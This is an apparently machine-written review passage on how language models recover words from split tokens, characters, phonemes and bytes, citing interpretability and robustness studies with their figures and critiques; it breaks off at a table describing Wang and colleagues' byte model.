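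Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary expansion gives indirect evidence that late layers learn to convert words into their usual tokens. When the next word was one they had added to Llama 2's vocabulary, the model often still predicted the first token of its original tokenization.

### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place detokenization in a wider account of what happens at each depth. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without any retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Middle layers mattered least, while intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model. From this and from measurements on three further model families, they propose four stages:

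| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine nearby tokens into words and names | early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build up features such as word meaning | probes for meaning do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into likely next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway |
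| Residual sharpening | remove unlikely tokens from the prediction | neurons that suppress particular tokens increase near the output |

The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the account a hypothesis, where the earlier version called it a framework. The more cautious word is appropriate because the evidence is much stronger for the first stage than for the others.

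Deleting the first layer gives the most dramatic result, but it is not the most informative test of detokenization. It would ruin predictions whether or not that layer joins tokens, because every later layer has learned to work with its output. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and place the joining just after it. They also describe a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that attends from the last token of a four-token word back to the first, which it does not do for random tokens. Busigin and Pinter provide stronger evidence from patching experiments, in which they found detokenization within the first 6% to 30% of layers in all twelve models they tested.

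For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers, but only at around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens shows that the model's next-token prediction is still very uncertain at that depth. The concept heads fit this stage better, since they are mostly in the early-middle layers and removing them harms tasks that depend on meaning.

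The evidence for the last two stages concerns next-token predictions in general. Lad and colleagues found that predictions become more certain from about the middle of the model, and that running some of the later layers twice makes predictions even more certain. They also tested whether the neurons that promote or suppress tokens can jointly predict that the next token will end in "-ing". None of these experiments traced a split word from a single representation back to its tokens. A model would have to narrow down its predictions even if every word were one token, so these results are compatible with re-tokenization but are weak evidence for it.

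The boundaries between stages are uncertain too. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that several stages may overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may take different paths. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a later proposal with three stages, in which the model mixes information between tokens, compresses it and then refines its prediction. Both accounts begin with the exchange of information between tokens and end with the next-token prediction. They differ mainly about the middle layers, where much of the concept heads' processing happens.

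## What a subword model does with text split into characters

Most of the experiments so far left a model with its usual tokens or cut single words into a few pieces. A harsher test splits the whole text into single characters. Subword vocabularies usually have entries for single characters, so a model can receive "What is natural gas?" as 20 tokens, including spaces, instead of the usual five. If the model still answers questions well with the same weights, its layers must be building words, or something equally useful, from the letters.

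### How much accuracy survives

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models (models further trained to respond to requests) on 20 benchmarks. They split the text either into single characters or at random, choosing with equal probability among all the ways to cut the canonical tokens into smaller vocabulary entries. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

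| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures overstate how much ability the weaker models retain, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns some credit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 falls from 77.0% to 32.4% when it receives single characters. It keeps 42% of its accuracy, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so it keeps only about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. Qwen2.5 falls from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions, keeping nearly all of its accuracy by either measure.

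Larger models lose less accuracy when text is split into characters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models grade-school maths problems split into single characters. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The models did not mention the odd tokenization or try to restore the normal tokens before solving the problems, so any assembly seems to happen mainly in the hidden states, not in the written reasoning.

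Splitting text into characters tends to reduce accuracy less in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six benchmarks. With the text split into characters, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 41% of its accuracy, Gemma 3 12B lost 21% and Qwen3 8B lost 16%. Longer input explains only part of the loss. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits that were at most 5% longer than the canonical tokenization, accuracy on translated ARC questions still fell by about 3 points on average across 24 languages, compared with only 0.1 points in English.

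### Recognising words without continuing the text

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, seem much less robust to text split into characters. When Zheng and colleagues gave such requests to base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, the models produced strings such as "I aam glade tio hear", though these were sometimes on the right topic. Much of the improvement in robustness came with the first stage of instruction tuning, which trains a model on example responses.

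A model seems to learn to assemble words before instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat single words that it had received as characters. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. The base model therefore recognises the words but fails to write normal text after them.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions treat the split words as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. As evidence, they report that neither version could reliably distinguish a correctly spelled word, split into characters, from a real misspelling. The base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This fits their explanation, but a model that treated neither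 word as misspelled would score the same.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, provide further evidence that the ability develops in pretraining. They gave OLMo 2 7B a passage whose tokens they had split at random, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and measured the model's surprisal on the second copy (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token). Surprisal averaged about 0.06 nats per token, compared with about 2.5 without the first copy. An attention head that only copies tokens could not achieve this, because the two copies have few tokens in common. The model has to connect the pieces of a word to the single token that spells it. The benefit of seeing the first copy grew during pretraining.

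Jain and colleagues also compared the hidden states at the end of canonical and re-split versions of the same programming prompts. Over pretraining, these states moved closer together in every layer they plotted except the last, which differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step. The states never became identical, so the way the text was split leaves some trace even in a fully trained model.

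### The word recovery score

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the canonical tokens inside models that were receiving single characters. They compared each hidden state with the input embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had done for artificially split words, and kept the five best-matching vocabulary entries at each position. The word recovery score at layer $\ell$ is

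$$R_\ell = \frac{|T \cap P_\ell|}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of distinct tokens in the canonical tokenization, and $P_\ell$ is the set of entries among the five best matches at one or more positions.

For "What is natural gas?", $T$ contains "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?". The 20 character positions produce up to 100 guesses. Suppose that at some layer the guesses include "What" at its "t", "is" at its "s", "natural" at its "l", and "?" at the question mark, but do not include "gas" at any position. The score is then 4/5, or 80%.

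Yang and colleagues calculated the score at every layer for three instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table compares each model's highest score across layers with the percentage points of accuracy it lost when its input was split into characters.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B: lost | recovered | Qwen2.5 7B: lost | recovered | Llama 3.2 3B: lost | recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
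| ARC-Easy | 3.5 | 96.8% | 2.3 | 53.8% | 35.8 | 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.0 | 96.6% | 4.0 | 55.4% | 33.8 | 71.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.9 | 96.4% | 9.1 | 51.1% | 33.4 | 55.9% |
| OpenbookQA | 7.8 | 95.7% | 8.2 | 51.6% | 30.8 | 58.6% |

In all three models, hidden states computed from letters come to resemble the vectors of whole tokens that were never in the input. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers and keeps them readable throughout, while Llama recovers about a quarter early on and most of the rest in a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues found similar curves when they split the text at random into larger pieces.

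However, the score counts tokens as recovered too easily. In the example, "gas" could appear among the guesses at the "l" of "natural" just because it often comes next. The score would then rise to 100% even if no hidden state at "g", "a" or "s" represented the word. This is a particular concern for Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding. The method is therefore the ordinary logit lens in that model and can pick up next-token predictions. The question mark also counts as recovered if it appears among the guesses, although a single character needs no assembly.

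Yang and colleagues checked for stray matches by counting a token only if it appeared among the guesses at its own characters. This lowered the scores slightly but did not change the shape of the curves across layers. Using only the top guess instead of the top five also lowered the scores but left the pattern intact. Pooling guesses therefore inflates the scores but does not create the pattern.

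### Recovery does not predict robustness across families

In the table, models that recover more of the canonical tokens do not consistently lose less accuracy. They should if models answer questions by first recovering those tokens. Llama recovers more than Qwen on every benchmark, yet it loses between three and sixteen times as many points. Size does not explain the gap. Llama is the smallest of the three models, but a Qwen2.5 model of the same size loses only 6.7 points on ARC-Easy.

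Mistral 7B is an even clearer exception. Yang and colleagues report that its recovery curve is broadly similar to Qwen2.5 7B's. Yet on ARC-Easy, Qwen loses 2.3 points, while Mistral falls from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. A model evidently needs more than readable words to answer well.

They may not be necessary either, at least in the form that the score detects. Qwen's recovery rate falls from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more characters. Longer tokens include many of the content words that a science question depends on, yet Qwen answers nearly as well as usual. It may represent these words in a form unlike their input embeddings, or work from smaller pieces.

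The relation between recovery and robustness looks clearer within a model family. On ARC-Easy, the loss shrinks from 24.5 points to 6.7 and then 2.3 as Qwen2.5 grows from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters, and from 33.7 to 3.5 as Gemma 2 grows from 2 to 9 billion. Recovery in the early layers also strengthens with size. Yang and colleagues therefore tie robustness to early recovery rather than to the highest score at any layer. This refinement is reasonable, but it rests on five models in two families, and larger models also improve in many other ways that could make them robust.

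### Removing the word from the hidden states

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models use the words they recover. For each canonical token $t$, they took its vector $w_t$ from the unembedding and changed the hidden states at the token's characters:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - (h_j \cdot w_t)\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length one, the formula removes exactly the hidden state's component along $w_t$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With a longer vector, the formula would subtract too much. For "natural", the change applies at all seven letters, in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

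When the removal started in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially in all three models. When it started deeper, accuracy quickly returned to its normal level for character input. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models need the recovered words early on and have finished using them by the later layers. In Llama, removal greatly reduced accuracy in the early layers, where only a quarter of the tokens were readable, but had little effect after most of the others had become readable. The researchers infer that the first words recovered matter most.

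The late starts are a partial control because they show that deleting these directions isn't harmful everywhere. But an early start also changes more layers and gives errors more computation to spread through. The early layers may simply be fragile, since Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer ruined every model they tested. Llama's result also fits this explanation, because most of its words are not yet readable when the removal causes harm.

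A better control would remove the vector of an unrelated word, such as "piano", from the letters of "natural" in the same layers, much like the unrelated-word patches that Busigin and Pinter used. In their additional experiments, Yang and colleagues vary the splits, the models, the number of guesses and the positions they search, but they do not report a control that removes unrelated directions. The control would also have to delete a comparable amount of the hidden state, because removing a random direction among thousands of dimensions would usually delete almost nothing.

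Such controls sometimes change the conclusion. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) also deletes information from hidden states to test whether a model needs it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three ways of doing this. With one of them, in two out of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's performance on its main task more than the targeted removal did.

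Qwen2.5 7B presents a second difficulty because it has separate matrices for input and output. Yang and colleagues found the words with the input embeddings but removed them with vectors from the output matrix, so in this model they deleted a different direction from the one they had used to find the word.

### Blocking attention between the letters of a word

The other intervention targets how the model combines letters. Yang and colleagues masked attention among the characters of each canonical token, so that the "l" of "natural" could not attend to the six letters before it. They left attention between different words unchanged.

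Masking from the early layers onward lowered accuracy substantially, while masking only later layers had a much smaller effect. Masking only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in all three models on all four benchmarks. This matches the findings on ordinary split words, where early attention combines the pieces. It also links the two measurements, since early masking reduces both recovery and accuracy.

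To check that masking does not simply break the model, Yang and colleagues gave it "What is the capital of France?" split into characters and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from over 99.9% to 18%, followed by Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%, with Madrid and London ranked lower. The model's leading answers were still capital cities, but it no longer strongly favored the capital of France.

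This is the paper's most persuasive result, although it comes from a single prompt. A general failure would hardly have produced a list of mostly European capitals. "Paris" remained the top answer, perhaps because later positions could still attend to each letter of "France" separately.

Across whole benchmarks, the masking has the same weakness as the removal: it cuts most characters off from their nearest neighbours, which a model might need whether or not it forms words. A fair comparison would mask blocks of the same lengths, shifted by a few characters to straddle the word boundaries. If that did less harm, the boundaries would matter. Without that comparison, the experiments show only that nearby letters have to exchange information early on, which would also be true of a model that worked with syllables or other fragments.

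Together, the two interventions make it likely that these models rely at least partly on recovered words, though they may also use the letters in other ways to produce answers. Zheng and colleagues found that single-character input improves performance on some tasks that depend on spelling, so the letters must remain available alongside any words the model forms.

### Why a model trained on bytes may differ

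Turning letters back into its usual tokens helps a subword model because its later layers learned to work with hidden states that began as the vectors of those tokens. If the early layers can bring "n", "a", "t", "u", "r", "a", "l" close to the vector for "natural", the rest of the network can run much as it would on normal text. Ordinary training also teaches the model to do this to some extent, because typos and unusual capitalization break familiar words into small pieces.

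A model trained on bytes has no vector for "natural" in its table of 256 entries, and its later layers were not trained to use one. It may still form words, since representing the word so far helps to predict the next byte. But it could also use smaller or larger units, or form them at different depths. The word recovery score could not show which of these happens, because there would be no vocabulary entry to compare with the hidden states. Yang and colleagues list byte-level tokenization among the cases their analysis does not cover.

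Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so the model learned the language from very small units. Ghosh and Jyothi found that splitting Gujarati questions fully into characters lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy only from 54.3% to 52.8%. Gemma 3 12B, whose tokenizer uses larger pieces for Gujarati, fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. The loss in accuracy therefore depends partly on how much the new units differ from those the model trained on.

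Mehta and colleagues' repetition test recovered whole Gujarati words from the hidden states of a larger Qwen3 model, so words can form even when the tokenizer splits text into little more than characters. But the model also learned English and many other languages from much larger tokens, and that training may have shaped how it handles Gujarati. Testing whether words form without whole-word tokens requires a model that has never received them.

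## Word boundaries in models trained on characters or phonemes

Some researchers have trained models on single characters or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and also removed the spaces from the training text, so that nothing marks where one word ends and the next begins. To say that such a model discovers words can mean three things:

- The statistics of the text reveal where the boundaries are.
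- The model's hidden states encode the boundaries.
- The model computes with word-sized units, so that its later predictions depend on a vector for the whole word.

A hidden state could encode that a word has just ended without encoding which word it was, so evidence that a model detects word boundaries is not necessarily evidence that it identifies the words.

### Why prediction error rises at the start of a word

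The oldest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) generated 200 sentences from a 15-word vocabulary and joined them into a stream of 4,963 letters without spaces. He then trained a network with 20 hidden units to predict each next letter. The prediction error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the network read more of the word.

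A small example shows why. Suppose a text consists of the words "boy", "by", "girl", "lived", "many", "sea", "the" and "they", all equally frequent and in random order. For a predictor that has learned this perfectly, the surprisal of each letter in "girltheyboy", in bits (logarithms to base 2), is:

| Letter | g | i | r | l | t | h | e | y | b | o | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
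| Surprisal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One word in eight begins with "g", so that letter carries 3 bits of information. The rest of "girl" is then certain and adds none. Two of the eight words begin with "t", so that letter carries 2 bits. After "the", the word may end or continue as "they", and either outcome adds 1 bit. "Girl", "the" and "they" therefore carry 3 bits each, mostly in the first letter because it rules out most of the vocabulary.

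Elman's network showed the same ambiguity at the "y" of "they". He also noted that words often found together could look like a single unit.

His result supports only the first claim, that word boundaries can be inferred from the text, because any good enough predictor will show the same rise in error, however it works internally. *BabyLM's First Words* (Goriely and Buttery, 2025) describes earlier segmentation programs that calculated similar cues from counts of short sequences, without a neural language model.

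In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) observed that a 64-layer transformer's predictions were least certain at the first character of a word and became more confident and accurate as the word went on. However, they trained the model on text with spaces and illustrated the pattern with a single passage. The model had clearly learned how particular words are spelled. When a passage broke off after "pr", all 36 completions with a probability above 0.001 were real or plausible words, such as "proven" and "predictable".

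A fall in prediction error within a string doesn't show that the model has stored the string as a word, because the model may be copying it from earlier in the text. Al-Rfou and colleagues put the invented name "zjakdmu bmijwxn" into a passage and repeated it 434 characters later. At the second occurrence, the model gave the "z" a low probability but then copied the rest of "zjakdmu" correctly.

### A neuron that peaks at word ends

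Evidence for the second claim has to come from inside the model. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, examined a recurrent network they had trained on about 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, with the spaces kept. They found that one of its 256 neurons (dimensions of the hidden state) often peaks at the end of a word and also at some boundaries inside words, such as after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

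Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think this neuron is more likely to mark the end of a familiar string than to predict the next space. It did not peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows, and its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability the model gave to a space.

They then trained a second network to find the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, from the language model's hidden states. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The score was 68.9 at boundaries where a word could also have ended, as in "drink|ing", but only 27.6 at others, as in "dis|like". The second network also wrongly split "antenna" after "ant". The language model therefore seems to have learned morpheme boundaries mainly by generalizing from word boundaries.

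The surrounding sentence also appears to affect where boundaries fall. The second network placed a boundary after the "in" of "included" in "the English term propaganda included", where the preposition "in" could follow "propaganda". It placed none after the "in" of "intensely" in "the Himalayan regions of intensely", where the preposition could not follow "of".

These results support the claim that the hidden states encode boundaries, at least in this network. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez caution that other networks may not have such a neuron. They also did not change its activation to test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

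### Removing the spaces from the training text

In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained recurrent networks on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with the spaces removed but the punctuation kept. The training texts ranged from 463 million words in Italian to 2.3 billion in English. The best networks were LSTMs, whose gates help them retain information over long spans.

In each language, the activation of one LSTM neuron correlated with the ends of words, at between 0.57 and 0.69. Since these models had never received a space, the signal cannot have come from learning to predict one. Hahn and Baroni also trained simple classifiers to detect word-final characters, using equal numbers of word-final and other positions and testing on words that were not in the classifiers' training data:

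| Language | Best single neuron | Full hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 75.5% | 82.9% |

The German single-neuron classifier's errors suggest that the signal tracks recurring strings of several sizes. The classifier often missed the boundary inside "bis zu" ("up to") and "Los Angeles", and it often split "haupt" ("main") from compounds such as "Hauptstadt" ("capital"). Some of these count as errors only because German spelling puts the spaces elsewhere.

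Hahn and Baroni also tested abilities that seem to require words. On a test of filling a gap in a sentence from five options, a character LSTM trained on novels without spaces scored 59.0%, compared with 63.3% for a comparable word-level model. Guessing would give 20%. In Italian, the character LSTM preferred the article with the right gender for a noun in 93.1% of cases, even with an adjective between them, compared with 97.4% for the word-level model.

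German is a harder test because a noun's form often doesn't reveal its gender, so a model has to learn, for example, that "Baum" ("tree") takes the article "der". The character LSTM could still match the article to the noun when an adjective separated them, while a baseline that counted short word sequences fell to chance.

This is the closest these early studies come to the third claim, because the model's own predictions depend on facts about particular words. But those predictions do not require a vector for the whole word. After "der", the network could make "B", "a", "u" and "m" each slightly more likely in turn, without ever combining them into one representation. Hahn and Baroni suggest that such a network stores its lexicon implicitly, distributed over its weights.

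### Phoneme models in 31 languages

Goriely and Buttery trained small transformers with the GPT-2 design on transcripts of speech that children hear. Each phoneme is one token. They removed the word boundaries but kept a token that marks the end of each utterance, so "what do you see" reaches the model as an unbroken run of phonemes followed by that token. Because the amount of text varies greatly between languages, they trained four sets of models:

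| Training text | Parameters | Layers | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 20,000 words | 400,000 | 2 | 31 |
| about 180,000 words | 600,000 | 3 | 17 |
| about 500,000 words | 5 million | 6 | 11 |
| about 5 million words | 19 million | 6 | 1 (English) |

They first tried to recover word boundaries from the models' predictions alone, using four cues. Three are the measures that Al-Rfou and colleagues had plotted: entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are), the surprisal of the actual next phoneme, and that phoneme's rank among the predictions. The fourth is the probability that the utterance ends at that point. For each cue, they placed a boundary at every local peak, wherever the value passed a threshold, or wherever it rose by more than a set amount.

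Each rule makes different errors. Two neighbouring positions can't both be peaks, so the peak rule can't mark the boundaries on both sides of a one-phoneme word. In "can I help you", it missed the boundary between "I" and "help" with all four cues. It also treats tiny peaks as boundaries, and with three of the cues it put one inside "fingers".

The probability that the utterance ends was the best cue in 17 of the 31 smallest models, 12 of the 17 in the next set, 8 of the 11 in the third, and the single largest model. The best cue varies by language:

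| Language | 20,000 words | 180,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (North America) | utterance end | utterance end | utterance end |
| French | utterance end | utterance end | utterance end |
| Japanese | utterance end | utterance end | utterance end |
| German | utterance end | entropy | entropy |
| Spanish | rank | entropy | entropy |
| Indonesian | surprisal | utterance end | utterance end |

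The success of this cue slightly weakens the claim that the models learned without boundaries. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so the utterance token directly marks some word boundaries. A model can learn which phonemes tend to come before that token and assign it a higher probability after similar phonemes in the middle of an utterance.

Goriely and Buttery also trained a linear probe on the final layer to distinguish word-final phonemes from others. As in Hahn and Baroni's test, the two classes were equally common and the test words were new. For every language, both the probe and the best segmentation rule did significantly better on trained models than on untrained ones. Scores rose as the training text grew from 20,000 to 180,000 words, but barely improved after that.

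The untrained models matter because their scores vary greatly between languages:

| Language | Untrained score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 68% (probe) | four vowels end 84% of words |
| French | 51% (probe) | words end in a wide range of phonemes |
| Cantonese | 55 (segmentation F1) | 2.4 phonemes per word on average |
| Quechua | 20 (segmentation F1) | 6.2 phonemes per word on average |

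In Italian, a probe can do well just by identifying the current phoneme, which even an untrained network's hidden state contains, so the usual assumption that guessing gives 50% is wrong. The same problem probably affects Hahn and Baroni's Italian result of 82.9%, since written Italian words also mostly end in one of a few vowels. Segmentation scores depend on word length because random boundaries are more often correct when words are short. Roughly 1 in 2.4 would be correct for Cantonese and 1 in 6.2 for Quechua. Goriely and Buttery conclude that comparisons between languages are unreliable, but comparisons between trained and untrained models of the same language are sound.

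The segmentation results support the first claim for all 31 languages, and the probe supports the second. But the two results are not fully independent, because the unembedding computes the utterance token's score linearly from the same final hidden state that the probe reads. If that score is higher at word ends, the probe can succeed by recovering it. A successful probe on the middle layers would be better evidence that the model tracks boundaries for some purpose other than scoring that token.

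The probe also can't support the third claim. Its success on new words depends on something that word ends have in common, so it measures whether a word has ended but doesn't identify the word.

The transcripts may make the task easier than real speech would, because software produced them from written text, without accents or other natural variation. The scoring also treats written spaces as the correct word boundaries, although a frequent phrase may work as a single unit in speech.

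### Familiar words or familiar sounds

In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, character models easily and consistently give real words a higher probability than matched nonwords, which subword models struggle to do. Character models also learn words before syntax, while subword models learn both at the same time.

However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned individual words. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) examined BabySLM, a widely used test of this kind for phoneme models, in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*. In 70.3% of its pairs, the real word has the more typical three-phoneme sequences. A model could therefore score about 70% just by preferring sequences that sound like English.

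Ku and Pierrehumbert then built 2,000 pairs in which the nonword has the more typical sound sequences. All eight of their models scored near or below chance on these pairs. The models read multi-phoneme tokens and predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides, so the result may not apply to models that read one phoneme at a time. The pairs are also hard because their real words have unusual sound sequences. Even so, the result shows how much of a good score can come from typical sound sequences.

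In a further experiment, Goriely and Buttery built tokenizers that merge phonemes where a model's boundary cues are weakest, then trained new models on the resulting tokens. The BabySLM word score rose from 71.2% with ordinary BPE to 81.3% with the entropy cue and 84.4% with the utterance-end cue. The BPE score is barely above what typical sounds alone could give, while the other two are well above it. The boundaries are useful for designing tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that the original phoneme model used the segments between them as units.

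*Do speech foundation models really learn words? (2026)* studies a similar problem in HuBERT, a model of recorded speech that learns by predicting masked stretches of audio. A linear probe can identify words from HuBERT's hidden states, but it might be relying on nearby phonemes. When the information that sequences of up to three phonemes could explain was removed, a lexicon became easier to discover in what remained. The paper treats this as strong evidence that HuBERT handles words as units, but notes that the model might combine enough context to identify a word without building a separate representation of it.

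Activation patching between the ends of words could help settle this for character models, as it did for split words in Llama 2, but none of these studies of character and phoneme models tried it.

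## Local units inside byte-level transformers

Experiments on byte-level transformers come closer to testing whether later computation depends on word-sized units, because some of them remove byte positions and measure what the model can still do. These models are flat byte transformers, which keep one position per byte in every layer, so any longer unit has to form in the hidden states.

Two of the studies use ByT5, the byte-level counterpart of Google's multilingual subword model mT5. Both models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input without a causal mask, so every position can attend to the text on both sides. The decoder generates the output one token at a time, attending to the encoder's final hidden states and to the tokens it has already generated.

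### How much each translated byte depends on the source text

If ByT5 translated word by word, the source text should matter most at the start of each output word, and the rest of the word should depend more on the letters already written. Letter-by-letter translation should instead make each output byte depend on the source to about the same degree.

In *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023) tested this with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in one byte's embedding would affect the probability of the next output byte. They calculated a gradient for every source byte and every earlier output byte, then scaled the results to sum to one, so that the total for the source bytes is the source's share of the influence.

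The source share falls over the course of a sentence because the model has more of its own output to build on as the translation grows. Bytes late in a word also tend to come late in the sentence, so Edman and colleagues divided each share by the average for its position in the sentence. After this correction, the source share still peaks at the start of a word, then drops to its average level around the third position for languages in the Latin script and around the sixth for Russian, whose letters take two bytes each. Within a word, most of the remaining influence comes from the word's own earlier letters.

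The peak at word starts gets sharper as the number of training sentence pairs grows from 400 to 250,000. When a model fine-tuned on German translates Dutch or Limburgish, the pattern is about as smooth as with 400 pairs. The English output contains spaces in every case, so spaces alone can't explain the sharper peak. Edman and colleagues attribute the sharpening to learned links between particular source and target words.

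This timing fits word-by-word translation, but it doesn't require a vector for each word. Prediction error also falls within a word. Once a translation has reached "hous", the model can predict the "e" with little more information from the source. Edman and colleagues also added up the influence of all the source bytes, so their measure can't show whether information about a source word comes from one position or several.

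ByT5 can also copy letter by letter when that helps. Edman and colleagues replaced proper nouns in the test sentences with random strings of letters. After fine-tuning on only 400 sentence pairs, ByT5 copied 91% of the strings correctly, compared with 25% for mT5.

Another of their experiments suggests that ByT5's early layers perform some of the functions of a subword model's embeddings. They scored translations into English from about 200 languages on chrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Increasing the number of German–English training pairs from 10,000 to 250,000 lowered ByT5's average score on the other source languages from 37.7 to 23.4. Freezing the first quarter of the encoder's layers partway through training prevented almost all of this loss, leaving the score at 37.2. In mT5 the loss was much smaller, and freezing the embeddings alone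 prevented it.

Edman and colleagues infer that most language-specific processing in ByT5's encoder happens in its first quarter. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares probes on the same two models and similarly suggests that character-level models may need more layers to capture how words are built. Both results are consistent with a model that assembles words in its early layers. However, the freezing experiment shows only where further training is harmful, not what the layers compute.

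### Deleting bytes after the third layer

Kallini, Murty and colleagues (2024), in *MrT5*, tested how many positions a byte model can do without. They added a small gate after the third layer of ByT5's encoder. For the hidden state $h_i$ at each position, it computes

$$G_i = -30\,\sigma\big(w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_i) + b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1. A gate value near 0 keeps the position and a value near −30 deletes it. During training, the later encoder layers and the decoder add $G_i$ to every attention score for position $i$. Adding −30 divides the position's unnormalised attention weight by about ten trillion, which in effect hides it from the rest of the model. After training, the model removes every position with a value below −15, which shortens the sequence.

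Kallini and colleagues started from a pretrained ByT5 with 300 million parameters and trained it further on 15 languages. They added a term to the loss that rewards deletion and adjusted its strength to reach targets between 30% and 70%. Models with the 50% target did about as well as ByT5 on two multilingual tests:

| Test | Positions removed | ByT5 | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 55.6% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
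| Answering questions about a passage (TyDi QA, exact match) | 47.5% | 69.9% | 68.3% |

On a task that requires finding a reversed word in a string of letters, a model with the 70% target removed 74.5% of positions and solved 72.0% of the puzzles. Kallini and colleagues describe this accuracy as competitive with ByT5's.

With deletion, the loss in ordinary prediction was generally a little higher than ByT5's. But the gate did better than other ways of shortening the sequence to the same length, including random deletion, deleting the ends of words, and pooling neighbouring positions. On XNLI, a model that halved the sequence with a fixed convolution reached only 49.9% accuracy.

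Kallini and colleagues found that the loss was higher when the gate that deletes bytes came after layer 1 or 2, and that it levelled off from layer 3. The first layers therefore seem to move information from the deleted positions into the ones that remain. If the deleted bytes were simply redundant, as vowels often are in English, the number of layers before the gate should make little difference.

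A small model that Kallini and colleagues trained from scratch gives a clearer example. Its task was to copy random letters but write "D" in place of each "ABC". Its gate learned to delete every "B" and the "C" of each "ABC", yet the model still produced 99.2% of the sequences without an error. The shortened input must therefore still distinguish "ABC" from a plain "A", most likely through the hidden state at the "A". An encoder has no causal mask, so it can combine information about a unit at any of the unit's bytes, not only the last.

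These experiments show that a byte model can learn to work with less than half its positions. They are weaker evidence that ByT5 did anything similar before the extra training, because that training rewarded merging. It took only a few thousand steps, however, so ByT5 may already have had useful local summaries. The remaining positions need not correspond to words, since the gate was trained only to keep the loss low at a given rate of deletion.

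### The byte model that Wang and colleagues tested

Wang and colleagues looked for local units in a model that had no gate and no training to shorten its input. Their main byte model has about 1 billion parameters and 28 layers, and it predicts text from left to right. They describe the local units as emerging implicitly from byte-level training. The model keeps one position per byte throughout, but it has several features that help it combine neighbouring bytes:

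| Feature | Byte model | Subword model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training on averaged groups of four | first 30% of updates | none |
| Embeddings for longer sequences | the last 5, 6, 7 and 8 bytes | none |
| Width of the convolutions | 16 bytes | 4 tokens |

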